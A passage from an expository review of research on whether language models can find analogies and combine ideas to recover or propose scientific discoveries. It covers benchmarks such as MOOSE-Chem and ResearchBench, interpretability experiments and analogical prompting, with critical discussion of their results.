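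The models were GPT-4, DeepSeek V3, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 3 mini and o3-mini. Only the last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Afterwards, everyone answered whether they had used a story, which allows two measures:

- *Precision* is the share of the claimed uses of a story that were correct.
- *Recall* is the share of the cases where a story fitted in which the solver used it.

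Among the 107 students who got no hint, the results were:

| | Used it, and it fitted | Used it, but it did not fit | Did not use it, though it fitted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour story | 3 | 4 | 45 | 43% | 6% |
| Dolphin story | 13 | 0 | 46 | 100% | 22% |

With the hint, the students' precision was about 70% to 75% and their recall 20% to 40%. The models' recall was close to 100%, but most of them were less precise than the students. The reasoning models came near the students' level, with precision as high as 90%. The article suggests having a model propose many analogies and a person select among them.

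The models' recall is less impressive than it looks. Both stories were in the text they were given, so they had nothing to search for. A solver that always claimed to have used both stories would score 100% for recall and 50% for precision without any understanding. Without the hint to look for analogies, most of the models had a recall near zero, and the trade-off between finding analogies and matching them correctly appeared only with the hint.

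The reasoning models solved more problems than the students. With the hint, the models found the right solution 60% to 100% of the time, while 37% of the students solved the training problem and 9% solved the factory problem. GPT-5 judged the solutions by how closely they followed the intended chain of causes. However, sixteen runs of one model are not equivalent to sixteen people, and the students were beginners at business strategy.

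The errors also differed. On the training problem, students and the simpler models tended to follow surface similarity, for example by going from "targeted beams" to "targeted training programmes". The reasoning models more often built an argument. Several reasoned that, since the doctor split one strong beam into many weak ones, the company should replace its single training programme with a different one for each department. Like French's interpretation of the bidet, this mapping is orderly but wrong. It is also harder to catch than a surface error, because someone who reads only the argument will find nothing inconsistent in it.

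### Looking inside the models

Puzzle scores cannot establish how a model reaches its answers, so some researchers have examined the networks themselves. A language model passes text through many layers of calculation. Each layer contains small components called *attention heads*. At each word, an attention head gives different weights to the earlier words and copies information from those with the most weight.

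Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, on a very simple task. Webb, from the GPT-3 study, was one of the team. The model sees two examples of a pattern and completes a third:

cup moon cup, nail frog nail, sand bell …

Suppose a language model is given "cup moon cup", "nail frog nail" and then "sand bell", and has to supply the next word. The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "sand". If the examples had been "cup moon moon" and "nail frog frog", the pattern would be ABB and the answer "bell". Yang and colleagues tested this kind of problem with random words and word fragments, so knowing which words usually go together was no help. Llama3-70B got 95% right.

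They propose that the model solves the task in three stages, each with its own kind of head:

- *Symbol abstraction heads*, in the early layers, compare the third word of each example with the first two. At the second "cup", they find the match with the first word. What they pass on is the position of the match and not the word "cup", so the word becomes, in effect, "A".
- *Symbolic induction heads*, in the middle layers, work at the end of the text. They look back at how the earlier examples ended, find A both times, and predict A again.
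- *Retrieval heads*, in the later layers, turn A back into a word by finding which word has that role in the unfinished example. Here it is "sand".

To test this, Yang and colleagues ran the model on two texts and copied the output of particular heads from one run into the other. Suppose the second text is "moon cup cup, frog nail nail, bell sand …". The third word of each example is the same as in the first text, but it now plays the role of B. If a head encodes only the word, copying its output from the second run into the first should change nothing. If it encodes the role, the first run should follow the ABB pattern and end in "bell".

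They measured the effect with a score:

s = (new score for "bell" − new score for "sand") − (old score for "bell" − old score for "sand")

The scores are the numbers the model gives each possible next word before turning them into probabilities. If "sand" scored 12 and "bell" scored 8 before copying, and they scored 9 and 11 afterwards, then s = 2 − (−4) = 6. A value of s near zero means the copied output made little or no difference.

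Copying roles had an effect in the early layers at the last word of each example, and in the middle layers at the end of the text. These are the places where the proposed mechanism requires the first two kinds of head. To find the retrieval heads, Yang and colleagues used two texts with the same pattern but the last two words swapped. The effect then appeared in the later layers, again at the end of the text. The heads also gave the most weight to the words that the proposal predicts. In an ABA text, for example, the symbol abstraction heads mostly attended from the third word to the first, and in an ABB text from the third to the second.

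Yang and colleagues also did *ablation* experiments, switching off certain heads to check whether the model could still do the task. This tests whether the model depends on those heads, whereas copying shows only that a head's output can change the answer. The researchers conclude from the two kinds of experiment that the three-stage mechanism is necessary and sufficient for this task.

Nobody built symbol abstraction heads into Llama3-70B, and later work suggests that ordinary training can produce them. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), small networks trained from scratch on the same kind of task also developed these heads. However, the networks applied the rule to the final example differently, so the rest of the mechanism may vary between models.

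The experiments on ABA patterns are good evidence that a language model can treat a word as filling a role, which any analogy requires. Adding and subtracting word embeddings cannot do this for a new pair of arbitrary words. But an ABA pattern contains only one relation, "is the same as", and the model can check it by comparing words a few places apart. By contrast, the analogy between water and heat depends on several connected relations.

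*The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) comes closer to that size because it uses pairs of whole stories. In the middle layers of the models studied, a linear classifier, which separates two sets of points with a flat boundary, could increasingly tell analogous stories from others. When the models answered correctly, their internal representations of the words in the source story also lined up more closely with those in the target, even though the stories shared few words. This looks something like the mapping stage of analogy. The evidence is correlational, though, and a classifier may find information in a layer that the model never uses. Copying outputs between runs, as Yang and colleagues did, would be a stronger test.

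Mapping these stories correctly would not show whether a model can find an unfamiliar scientific analogy, because the researchers supplied both the source and the target. Familiar scientific analogies are also poor tests, because a model has probably read the answers. A physics equivalent of the shuffled alphabet would avoid this problem. Researchers could describe an imaginary world where liquid runs from low pressure to high, say that heat there behaves like the liquid, and ask which way heat moves between hot coffee and ice. A model that uses the mapping should answer that heat moves from the ice to the coffee, while one that repeats the textbook will answer that it moves from the coffee to the ice.

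## Can models find the combination behind a known discovery?

Researchers can also test a model on a published discovery by giving it only what scientists knew beforehand and checking whether it arrives at the same idea.

### Adding one inspiration at a time

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built such a test for chemistry in *MOOSE-Chem*, along with a system to attempt it. They assume that most chemistry hypotheses combine background knowledge with one to three *inspirations*, pieces of existing knowledge that nobody had connected to the problem in that way. For example, backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, combines a layered network (the background) with the chain rule from calculus (the inspiration). In a chemistry example, researchers wanted to produce deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, more efficiently, and the best existing methods used electricity. The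 new hypothesis added three inspirations: a ruthenium catalyst, an electrode containing nitrogen, and heavy water.

An inspiration doesn't have to resemble the problem, so combining the two is concept combination but only sometimes analogy. People who already know the discovery decide how to split it into parts, as with Thagard's 200 discoveries.

The system looks for the parts one at a time:

P(h | b) ≈ ∏ⱼ P(iⱼ | b, hⱼ₋₁, I) × P(hⱼ | b, iⱼ, hⱼ₋₁), for j = 1 to k

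Here b is the background, h the finished hypothesis, I the literature to search, iⱼ the inspiration added at step j, and hⱼ the partial hypothesis after that step. The first factor is the chance of finding the next inspiration, and the second is the chance of combining it correctly with what the system has so far. If each inspiration has a 0.8 chance of being found and a 0.5 chance of being combined correctly, the chance of reaching a hypothesis that needs three inspirations is (0.8 × 0.5)³, or about 6%.

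The formula follows from the rules of probability and two simplifying assumptions, that each step depends only on the background and the current partial hypothesis, and that the inspirations come in a fixed order. The order probably matters little in chemistry, but it can matter a lot in mathematics, where a proof may need its intermediate results in sequence.

Choosing papers one at a time makes the search much smaller. In *MOOSE-Star*, Yang and Bing (2026) estimate that the scientific literature contains about 10⁷ papers, which gives 10²¹ ways to choose three in order. Choosing them one at a time requires only 3 × 10⁷ checks. At a million checks a second, the first search would take about 32 million years and the second 30 seconds.

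Stepwise search depends on recognising a good inspiration before finding the others. If ruthenium looks no better than other metals until the electrode contains nitrogen, the search may discard it. MOOSE-Chem reduces this risk by keeping the 15 best partial hypotheses after each round.

Yang and Bing asked a mid-sized language model to skip the steps and go straight from the background to the hypothesis. It succeeded in 9.46% of attempts when the hypothesis needed one inspiration, 1.17% when it needed two and 0.23% when it needed three. For hypotheses that needed three inspirations, the same model picked the right paper out of 15 about 24% of the time and, when given the right paper, combined it correctly about 26% of the time.

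A single pass through all three steps would therefore succeed only about 0.02% of the time, which is worse than guessing the whole hypothesis at once. The advantage comes from repeating a failed step without starting again. That takes about eight attempts per inspiration, or 24 in all, compared with about 430 attempts at the whole hypothesis. But this only works if each step can be checked. In training, the published answer provides that check, which a scientist working on an open problem doesn't have.

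### Finding, composing and ranking

The MOOSE-Chem test uses 51 chemistry and materials papers from 2024, more than half of them from *Nature* or *Science*. Chemistry PhD students split each one into background, inspirations and hypothesis. The system ran on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023.

**Finding the inspirations.** GPT-4o read the titles and abstracts of 15 papers at a time and kept the three most promising. Three rounds of this cut 3,000 papers to 600, then 120, then 24. The 120 papers left after the second round included 87% of the true inspirations, and the final 24 included 71%. Random selections of the same sizes would include 4% and 0.8% on average.

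Many of the other papers were probably easy to rule out, since they were a random selection of highly cited chemistry papers. *ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) made this harder. It used a language model to split up 1,386 papers from 12 disciplines, including law and astronomy, and experts found no major error in 57 of the 62 they checked. For each paper, a model had to pick three candidates from about 75, two or three of which were true inspirations. A third of the wrong candidates were closely related to the paper, a third came from the same discipline, and a third from other disciplines.

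GPT-4o found 46% of the true inspirations when keeping 4% of the candidates, both overall and in chemistry alone. Its results ranged from 35% in physics to 75% in energy science. In MOOSE-Chem's test, it had found more than 80% at the same 4% cut.

The models' mistakes resemble those of Gick and Holyoak's students. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failures and attributed 56% to the models judging relevance by overlap in titles or abstracts, and 23% to them missing a useful paper from another discipline because it used different terms. The models were therefore weakest on the distant sources that such a search is supposed to find.

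**Composing the hypothesis.** Two chemistry PhD students scored MOOSE-Chem's hypotheses from 0 to 5 by how many of the published hypothesis's key points they covered. A 3 means that a hypothesis used two key points much as the paper did. The table shows the best score for each of the 51 papers:

| | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given the true inspirations | 9 | 12 | 22 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
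| Had to find them among 300 papers | 0 | 2 | 19 | 16 | 8 | 6 |

When given the right inspirations, the system scored 3 or better on 43 papers. When it had to find them itself, it scored 3 or better on 21 and never got full marks. These are best-case figures, because GPT-4o first compared the hypotheses with the published answer and passed only the closest few to the students. GPT-4o also scored more generously than the students. When the system was given the inspirations, GPT-4o gave a 5 to 28 papers, while the students gave a 5 to 9.

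Composing hypotheses was also difficult in ResearchBench. GPT-4o earned 53% of the available marks when given the true inspirations, and the best model, Qwen Plus, earned 57%. In about half of the failures, the model left out an important part of the background or an inspiration. In another 27%, it combined the pieces only superficially.

MOOSE-Chem writes several versions of each combination, criticises and revises them, and merges the best parts. It also adds inspirations over several rounds. Removing these two features lowered its best score per paper, as marked by GPT-4o, from 4.02 to 2.86, but hardly changed its average score (2.56 with them and 2.58 without). The extra attempts therefore help only if someone can pick out the best one.

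MOOSE-Chem's ratings hardly helped identify which of its hypotheses matched the published ones. In one run it wrote 7,659 hypotheses, about 150 per paper, and rated each without access to the answer. GPT-4o then compared them with the published hypotheses and gave 210 full marks. On average, those 210 were 49% of the way down the system's own ranking, or about 73rd out of 150. A random order would have put them about 75th.

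Models did better in ResearchBench, where they compared the published hypothesis with one alternative at a time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the published one 82% of the time and GPT-4o 60%. But a language model wrote the alternatives, so some models may have recognised the style of a real result. Many models also favoured whichever hypothesis came first. Llama-3.1-8B picked a different hypothesis on 92% of pairs when the order was reversed.

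### Newer models

Yang and Bing repeated the first two tasks on papers from October 2025, using newer models. To test retrieval, they asked each model to pick the one true inspiration from 15 papers, so random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

| Model | Found the inspiration | Composing score (out of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 5.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.0% | 7.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.5% | 7.82 |
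| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.9% | 6.70 |
| Small open model | 28.4% | 4.05 |
| Same small model, trained on earlier papers | 54.3% | 5.02 |

The newer models are better than GPT-4o at composing hypotheses but hardly better at retrieving papers. The composing scores may overstate the progress, because answers score higher when they cover more of the published hypothesis, and those from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were nearly twice as long as GPT-4o's. Retrieval may have improved more than the scores show, because a model gets no credit for choosing a different paper that would have worked just as well. Yang and Bing accept that some of the candidates counted as wrong may be valid alternatives.

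Training nearly doubled the small model's retrieval score, so the model can learn much of this skill from examples of past discoveries. Searching a larger collection was still difficult. Yang and Bing arranged 3,035 papers in a tree with at most 15 branches at each point. A search that always took the right branch would need about three choices, but the trained model needed 68 on average. That is fewer than the 218 that a method comparing all the papers needed.

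### Has the model already read the answer?

A model can pass these tests from memory if the discovery was in its training data. This problem is called *leakage*, and the usual defence is a temporal holdout, which tests the model only on work published after its training data ends. Artiles and colleagues' combination scores were tested this way, and MOOSE-Chem used only papers that first appeared online in 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended.

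Liu and colleagues checked for leakage by scoring the models again on papers published after July 2024. If the models had been relying on memory, their scores should have dropped, but they hardly changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose training data ran to June 2024, went from 41.5% to 42.4% on retrieval. The check adds little for GPT-4o, because every paper in the benchmark was already newer than its training data.

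A cutoff date does not remove every hint. A research group may have described its idea in an earlier paper, and a person who knows the answer may write a question that points towards it. The chemists who built MOOSE-Chem's test wrote a stricter version of each background to keep the solution out of it. A cutoff also becomes outdated as developers release new models. Yang and Bing chose October 2025 because it came after the training of the small models they were working with, but it may not have come after the training of GPT-5.4.

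Telling a current model to pretend it is living in an earlier year is not a reliable substitute, because later knowledge still gets through, especially when it is only causally connected to the question (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) instead rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical terms. This makes an answer harder to recall, but a model may still recognise a famous problem in plain words.

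### Models from before the discovery

A more thorough defence is to train a model only on old texts. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported that in February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis said a system able to do this would count as artificial general intelligence.

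Much of the material for general relativity was available by 1911. Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s, and Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and argued in 1907 that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. Einstein learned that his theory needed Riemann's geometry in 1912, when the mathematician Marcel Grossmann pointed it out to him. Even with this help with retrieval, he needed three more years to find equations that worked.

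Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind doubts that a language model could do the same. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he argues that a model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but could not come up with the assumptions, because there was too little data to infer them from and nobody can deduce a theory's starting points. He thinks this "jump" requires a model of the physical world based on more than text. His argument rests on how language models work, and only an experiment could settle it.

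Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried something close to Hassabis's test. According to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, Hla trained a model on texts from before 1900, then described to it phenomena that physicists of that period could already observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Mostly it failed, imitating the language of old physics without connecting the facts. For general relativity, Hla had even given it one of Einstein's main inspirations, the thought experiment about a person in a lift.

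These failures are weak evidence about language models in general, because the models trained on old texts are small. Those listed in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) have between 340 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained the largest, Talkie, on texts from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Talkie can learn some things its texts do not contain. When given a few example programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, models of this kind wrote some correct new ones.

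Levine and colleagues describe such models as free of contamination by construction, but this is true only if every document is dated correctly. Later text is on average about 41% harder for Talkie to predict than text from before its cutoff, as one would expect if the cutoff mostly works. Yet 张 reports that the model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. A later preface in an old book could reveal a discovery, and this leak would not show up in an average.

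### What the test already knows

If leakage can be ruled out, a recovered discovery shows that a system can get from the background to a good idea it has not read, but not how often its ideas are good. Each question in these tests has an answer, the literature supplied contains the right inspirations, and the scorers know which hypothesis to look for among the 150. A scientist with an open problem has none of these advantages and might have to test the hypotheses one by one. The scoring can also be too harsh, since a sound hypothesis that differs from the published one gets no marks.

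Tests built from successful papers also leave out ideas that looked equally good but failed. For example, a model would get full marks for proposing Neptune without being tested on Vulcan, a planet that was proposed for similar reasons but does not exist.

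## Does asking a model for analogies improve its research ideas?

A scientist with an open problem usually wants several different ideas worth testing, and mode collapse makes language models a poor source of them. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) distinguishes between a single model repeating the same ideas and models from different developers producing the same ideas as each other. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026), 15 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river.

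Training may be part of the cause. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites evidence that models trained further to follow instructions do worse than their original versions on tasks that call for unpredictable answers. It also cites evidence that models trained on other models' writing inherit and amplify its lack of variety.

*Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced *analogical prompting*, in which a model is prompted to recall three related problems and write out their solutions before attempting the new one. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (Shen, Druckmann and Zou, 2026) applied a similar idea to open research problems and required the analogy to come from another field.

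### From brain signals to earthquakes

Their method makes two calls to a language model. In the *extraction* step, the model lists the objects in the problem and the relations between them, then finds another field whose objects have the same relations. The prompt includes an instruction to match objects by function, in line with Gentner's structure-mapping theory. In the *search* step, the model receives the analogy and looks for an existing method in the other field that could solve the original problem.

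One of their examples concerns signals from the brain, which the model compared to earthquakes:

| Brain (target) | Earthquakes (source) |
|---|---|
| active groups of neurons | places where earthquakes start |
| brain tissue | the Earth's crust and mantle |
| electrical signals | seismic waves |

According to the model, in both cases something inside sends out waves that weaken as they cross uneven material, and sensors outside record them mixed together. The search step then proposed the double-difference algorithm, which seismologists use to locate earthquakes.

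Seismologists locate an earthquake from the times its waves reach several stations, but they know only roughly how fast waves travel through the rock. Suppose a computer model predicts that waves from two neighbouring earthquakes will reach a station in 19.2 and 19.4 seconds, but they take 20.0 and 20.3. The predictions are off by 0.8 and 0.9 seconds, mostly because waves travel more slowly through the real rock than in the model. Both sets of waves crossed nearly the same rock, so subtracting one error from the other removes most of that effect and leaves 0.1 seconds. At 6 km per second, this means the second earthquake was about 600 metres farther from the station, relative to the first, than the model had placed it. The algorithm adjusts the earthquakes' positions to make such differences as small as possible across many pairs and stations.

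The candidate inference is that researchers could locate neighbouring brain sources relative to each other, so that errors from the poorly known tissue between the sources and the sensors cancel. That general approach might work, but the algorithm itself would not, because it compares arrival times and the brain's electric fields reach sensors on the scalp almost instantly. Bartha's test would have caught this difference, since the model had listed travelling waves as a feature the two cases share. Shen and colleagues gave this analogy as an illustration and did not try it.

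### Counting different ideas

Shen and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. The *no-domain* baseline asks for a solution directly. The *cross-domain* baseline asks for a field with relevant methods and then for a solution from that field, but doesn't ask for an analogy. They tested all three on 50 problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are now about a year old. The problems came from 266 biomedical papers that a language model identified as borrowing their solutions from another field. Another model reduced each problem to a bare goal so that the wording would not reveal the source.

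For each problem, each model produced 50 solutions with each method. To measure how varied these were, Shen and colleagues used the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, designed to estimate how many really different items a collection contains. It starts from a table of the similarity between every pair of items, with 1 for identical and 0 for completely different. The score is

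V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of that table after dividing every entry by the number of items. The eigenvalues always add up to 1, and they are more equal when the items differ more. For two ideas with similarity s, they are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2:

| Similarity of the two ideas | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.38 |
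| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |

Two ideas with a similarity of 0.8 therefore count as about 1.4 ideas. The score does not measure the quality of the ideas, and Friedman and Dieng advise using it alongside a measure that does.

Pooling the three models gives 150 solutions per problem for each method:

| Average per problem | No-domain | Cross-domain | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi score of the solutions | 5.8 | 8.3 | 15.9 |
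| Differently named solutions | 86 | 99 | 133 |
| Source fields | 7.4 | 7.9 | 27.6 |

The analogies raised the Vendi score by 90% over the cross-domain baseline and by 173% over the no-domain baseline.

These scores understate how many different ideas there were. Shen and colleagues measured similarity with an OpenAI embedding model that Schaeffer and colleagues also used. Schaeffer and colleagues found that sharing a prompt typically gave two answers a similarity of about 0.7, even when they expressed different ideas. If 150 different ideas all had a similarity of 0.7 to one another, their Vendi score would be only about 8, so the cross-domain baseline's 8.3 does not mean that it produced only eight ideas. The embeddings may also have raised the analogies' scores, because a solution from chess uses chess vocabulary, which makes it look less like the others.

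The increase in source fields varied a lot between models. With analogies, Gemini 3 Flash drew on about 15 fields in 50 attempts, compared with 3 for the cross-domain baseline. GPT-5.2 drew on 4.5, compared with 3.6.

### Models have favourite analogies

Mode collapse also affects the analogies themselves. In *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) gave ten models everyday sentences, short stories and metaphors, and asked for ten different analogies to each. On average, the ten analogies fell into about two groups of subjects. Grok-4.5 had the most groups, 3.5, and the small model Qwen3-8B had fewer than two. For a sentence beginning "Don't judge a person", the models kept returning to books and quiet rivers. GPT-4o-mini did the grouping, and people who checked a tenth of the data agreed with it 95% of the time.

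Different models also chose similar subjects. Grok-4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had an overlap score of 0.72. Overlap was far lower in the KOMBINE benchmark, where researchers picked both concepts at random, so it may help to assign the source instead of letting the model choose it.

Shen, de Sousa and colleagues also tried several ways of making the models' word choices more random, which often increased variety but lowered quality. For one small model, Phi-4-mini, the most varied setting cut the average quality rating from 4.28 to 3.80 out of 5. Another small model, Mistral-7B, raised its diversity score from 0.33 to 0.53 while its quality fell only from 4.32 to 4.21. The results for science could be better or worse, because everyday sentences are easier to match than research problems, but familiar sayings may push models towards familiar comparisons.

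### New, but less reasonable

To test whether an idea was new, Shen, Druckmann and Zou had a language model write search queries for it, and a program kept the ten most similar papers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether anyone had already applied the method to that biomedical problem. The share of ideas it judged novel was:

| Model | No-domain | Cross-domain | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 22% | 50% |
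| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 27% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 38% | 69% |

"Novel" here means only that the search found no earlier use. A method that nobody has tried because it could not work counts as novel, and so does one whose earlier use the search missed. The judge was also unreliable on single ideas. On 98 ideas about language technology that experts had already rated, its yes-or-no ratings matched the experts' median rating 60% of the time. Two experts agreed 57% of the time, so the judge was about as good as an expert, but neither was much better than chance.

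Human judgments gave a similar result. Four biomedical AI researchers compared 50 pairs of ideas, each with one idea from an analogy and one from the cross-domain baseline, with two researchers judging each pair. They found the analogy idea more novel 78% of the time, but considered only 67% of the analogy ideas reasonable, compared with 86% of the baseline ideas. They also hardly agreed on which analogy ideas were reasonable, with an agreement score of 0.155, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

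Scientists need ideas that are both new and reasonable, but Shen and colleagues do not report how many ideas were both. If novelty and reasonableness were independent, combining the judge's novelty figures with the researchers' ratings would give a share of about 40% for the analogies and 25% for the cross-domain baseline. The true shares are probably lower, because the strangest ideas are likely to be the least reasonable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored how much each analogy would help solve its problem. The cross-domain baseline scored higher, averaging between 8.5 and 8.7 out of 10, while the analogy method averaged between 6.9 and 8.0, depending on the model.

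### Four ideas in practice

Shen and colleagues also chose one promising idea for each of four biomedical problems and had a coding agent, Claude Code, turn it into a working program with little human help. They switched to a web research tool for the search step because the ordinary models had invented sources and code.

The first problem was to predict how individual cells respond to a drug, because existing methods mostly learn the average response. The model compared cells to consumers, who react differently to the same economic policy, and proposed finite mixture models, which economists use to describe a population as a blend of subgroups. The distance between the predicted and real spread of responses was 1.65 for the existing method and 0.42 for the mixture model (lower is better). The mixture model was much worse at predicting the average change, scoring 0.08 against 0.47 (higher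 is better). Combining the two methods gave 0.13 for the spread, nearly 13 times lower than the existing method, and 0.45 for the average. These results come from one of the benchmark's six datasets.

The second problem was to identify which chemical messages between cells have an effect. The model compared a cell to a radio receiver that accepts only signals well above the background noise. The resulting method looks for activity in the receiving cell that stands out from what chance would produce. It scored 0.248 out of 1 on one measure, higher than all 14 existing methods, and was competitive on another.

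The third was to separate the influence of one half of a mouse's brain on the other from each half's own rhythm. The model compared the brain to traffic in a communications network and proposed PCMCI, a method for finding causes in data recorded over time, which came from climate research rather than telecommunications. Its results had a correlation of 0.729 with those of the published method. The two methods predicted the mouse's behaviour after a disturbance about equally well, with correlations of 0.335 for PCMCI and 0.317 for the published method, but both estimates are so uncertain that the true values could be zero.

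The last analogy came from chess. Oligonucleotides are short strands of DNA or RNA that can act as drugs, and the effect of a pattern in the strand depends on its position. Chess programs have long used tables that give each piece a value for each square, so that a knight is worth more in the centre than in a corner, and they blend one table for the opening with another for the endgame. The new method similarly blends one set of values for the ends of the strand with another for its middle. Adding it to a simple model improved 11 of 12 results. Combined with features from the original benchmark, it matched or beat the best published result in 4 of the 12, mostly by less than the margin of error.

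The four cases show that some of these ideas work, but not that analogies produce working ideas more often than other prompts do. Shen and colleagues did not implement any ideas from the two baselines, and they picked the promising analogies themselves. Their questions to the model also contained some of the insight. The one about oligonucleotides, for example, already stated that activity depends on the exact position of each pattern, and biologists have scored the letters of DNA by position since the 1980s. Generating the ideas costs about $0.02 per problem, but Shen and colleagues accept that not every analogy leads to a feasible solution and that testing the ideas remains the bottleneck.

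### Proposed battery materials

Testing is an even bigger obstacle when an idea is a new material. *LacMaterial* (Guo, 2025) used analogies to look for better solid electrolytes, which carry lithium ions through a battery without the usual liquid. It started from the ceramic Li₇La₃Zr₂O₁₂. Guo showed OpenAI's o3 the analogy between the atom and the solar system and asked for similar rules for improving electrolytes. The model suggested five sources of analogy: a data centre's network, an airport, voltage spikes, the postal system and a grid of city blocks.

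A data centre keeps running when a cable breaks because traffic takes another route. As a comparable battery material, o3 gave an electrode that contains two kinds of carbon, so that electrons can flow through one if the other fails. For the electrolyte, it proposed replacing some of the lanthanum (La) with neodymium (Nd) and some of the zirconium (Zr) with hafnium (Hf). It then worked out how much lithium would balance the electric charges. The 12 oxygen atoms carry a charge of −24, so the amount of lithium x must satisfy

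x + 3(2.5) + 3(0.5) + 4(1.4) + 4(0.6) = 24

which gives x = 7 and the formula Li₇La₂.₅Nd₀.₅Zr₁.₄Hf₀.₆O₁₂.

The arithmetic is right, but the mapping is weak. Both kinds of carbon conduct electrons, but neodymium and hafnium do not conduct lithium. Lithium ions move through gaps in the framework formed by the heavier atoms, and swapping some of those atoms does not obviously give the ions a second route.

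Guo ran the data-centre prompt ten times, generating ten formulas each time, and kept the five that came up most often. These five differed more from the original ceramic than the formulas from an ordinary prompt did, and one of the ordinary prompt's five "novel" formulas had already appeared in a journal. But choosing the most frequent formulas works against the aim of finding unusual ideas.

Guo did not make any of the five materials or calculate how well they would conduct lithium. A machine-learning model estimated that all five have negative total energy, which Guo took as a sign that they would be stable. This is a very weak test, because almost any solid has negative total energy, including many that would break down into other compounds. Testing for stability means comparing a material's energy with that of the compounds it could turn into.

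### Random sources for people and models

In the studies so far, the model chose its own analogies. Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, assigned the sources at random, which avoids the OpenIDEO study's problem of people choosing their own. The Princeton experiment covered ten everyday products, such as a backpack and a car. Half of the 140 participants had to transfer a property to each product from a random source, such as a cactus, a pickle or a government. The other half had to identify an unmet need for each product and propose a solution. Seven language models, including o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, did both tasks.

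o3 then rewrote every idea in the same short style and removed any mention of the source, and about 1,000 people rated the results from 1 to 5. People's ideas averaged 2.57 for originality when they started from a need and 2.93 when they started from a random source. The models' ideas were more original than people's in both conditions, but on average the random source did not make them significantly more original. The models may already draw on many fields without being prompted, although Liu and colleagues could not test this.

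For both, ideas were more original when the source was more distant from the product. The two best models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, gained only 0.02 points over all the pairs, but they gained 0.12 on the more distant half and 0.24 on the most distant tenth. These gains are small on a five-point scale. The more original ideas were also usually less feasible (correlation −0.74), which may help explain why concepts with distant sources did worse on OpenIDEO.

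People and models also borrowed different features from the sources. Given a pickle and a car, many people proposed green, bumpy paint, while a model proposed tiny capsules of brine that seal scratches and prevent corrosion. Given a cactus and a backpack, people added thorns to deter thieves, while a model added fine spines that collect drinking water from the air. Liu and colleagues compared the most original tenth of each group's ideas from random sources. People's ideas were as original as the models' but scored 0.81 points lower on usefulness.

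This difference doesn't seem to come from effort. When Liu and colleagues told several models to answer like a lazy person, the ideas became shorter but still mostly transferred functions. Models told to answer like an artist interested in appearances proposed green cars too. The prompt therefore partly determines which features a model transfers. The raters were members of the public judging consumer products, so the study provides little evidence on whether distant sources help with scientific problems, where an idea must also agree with what experts know.

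### Is it the analogy that helps?

Analogies might help because they carry a useful structure from one field to another, or only because they push a model away from its usual answers. Research on the original form of analogical prompting gives reason to doubt the first explanation. In *Relevant or Random*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) had models write either relevant or random examples before solving reasoning problems, and the random ones worked about as well or better. On a set of school mathematics problems, random examples from biology improved performance by 4%. The correctness of the examples mattered more than their relevance. Relevance may matter more for research ideas, because there the analogy is supposed to supply the method itself.

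Shen, Druckmann and Zou's comparison cannot show whether the analogies themselves improved the ideas, because the prompts differed in other ways. Only the analogy method's search prompt included an instruction not to look for direct biomedical solutions. That method also gave the search step a new, detailed description each time, while the cross-domain search used only the problem and the name of a field. Since a model named only three or four fields in 50 attempts, the cross-domain search repeated the same few prompts. This could explain why GPT-5.2's solutions were much more varied with analogies (a Vendi score of 8.1, compared with 4.4) even though it drew on hardly any more fields. The analogies may also have led it to different methods within the same fields.

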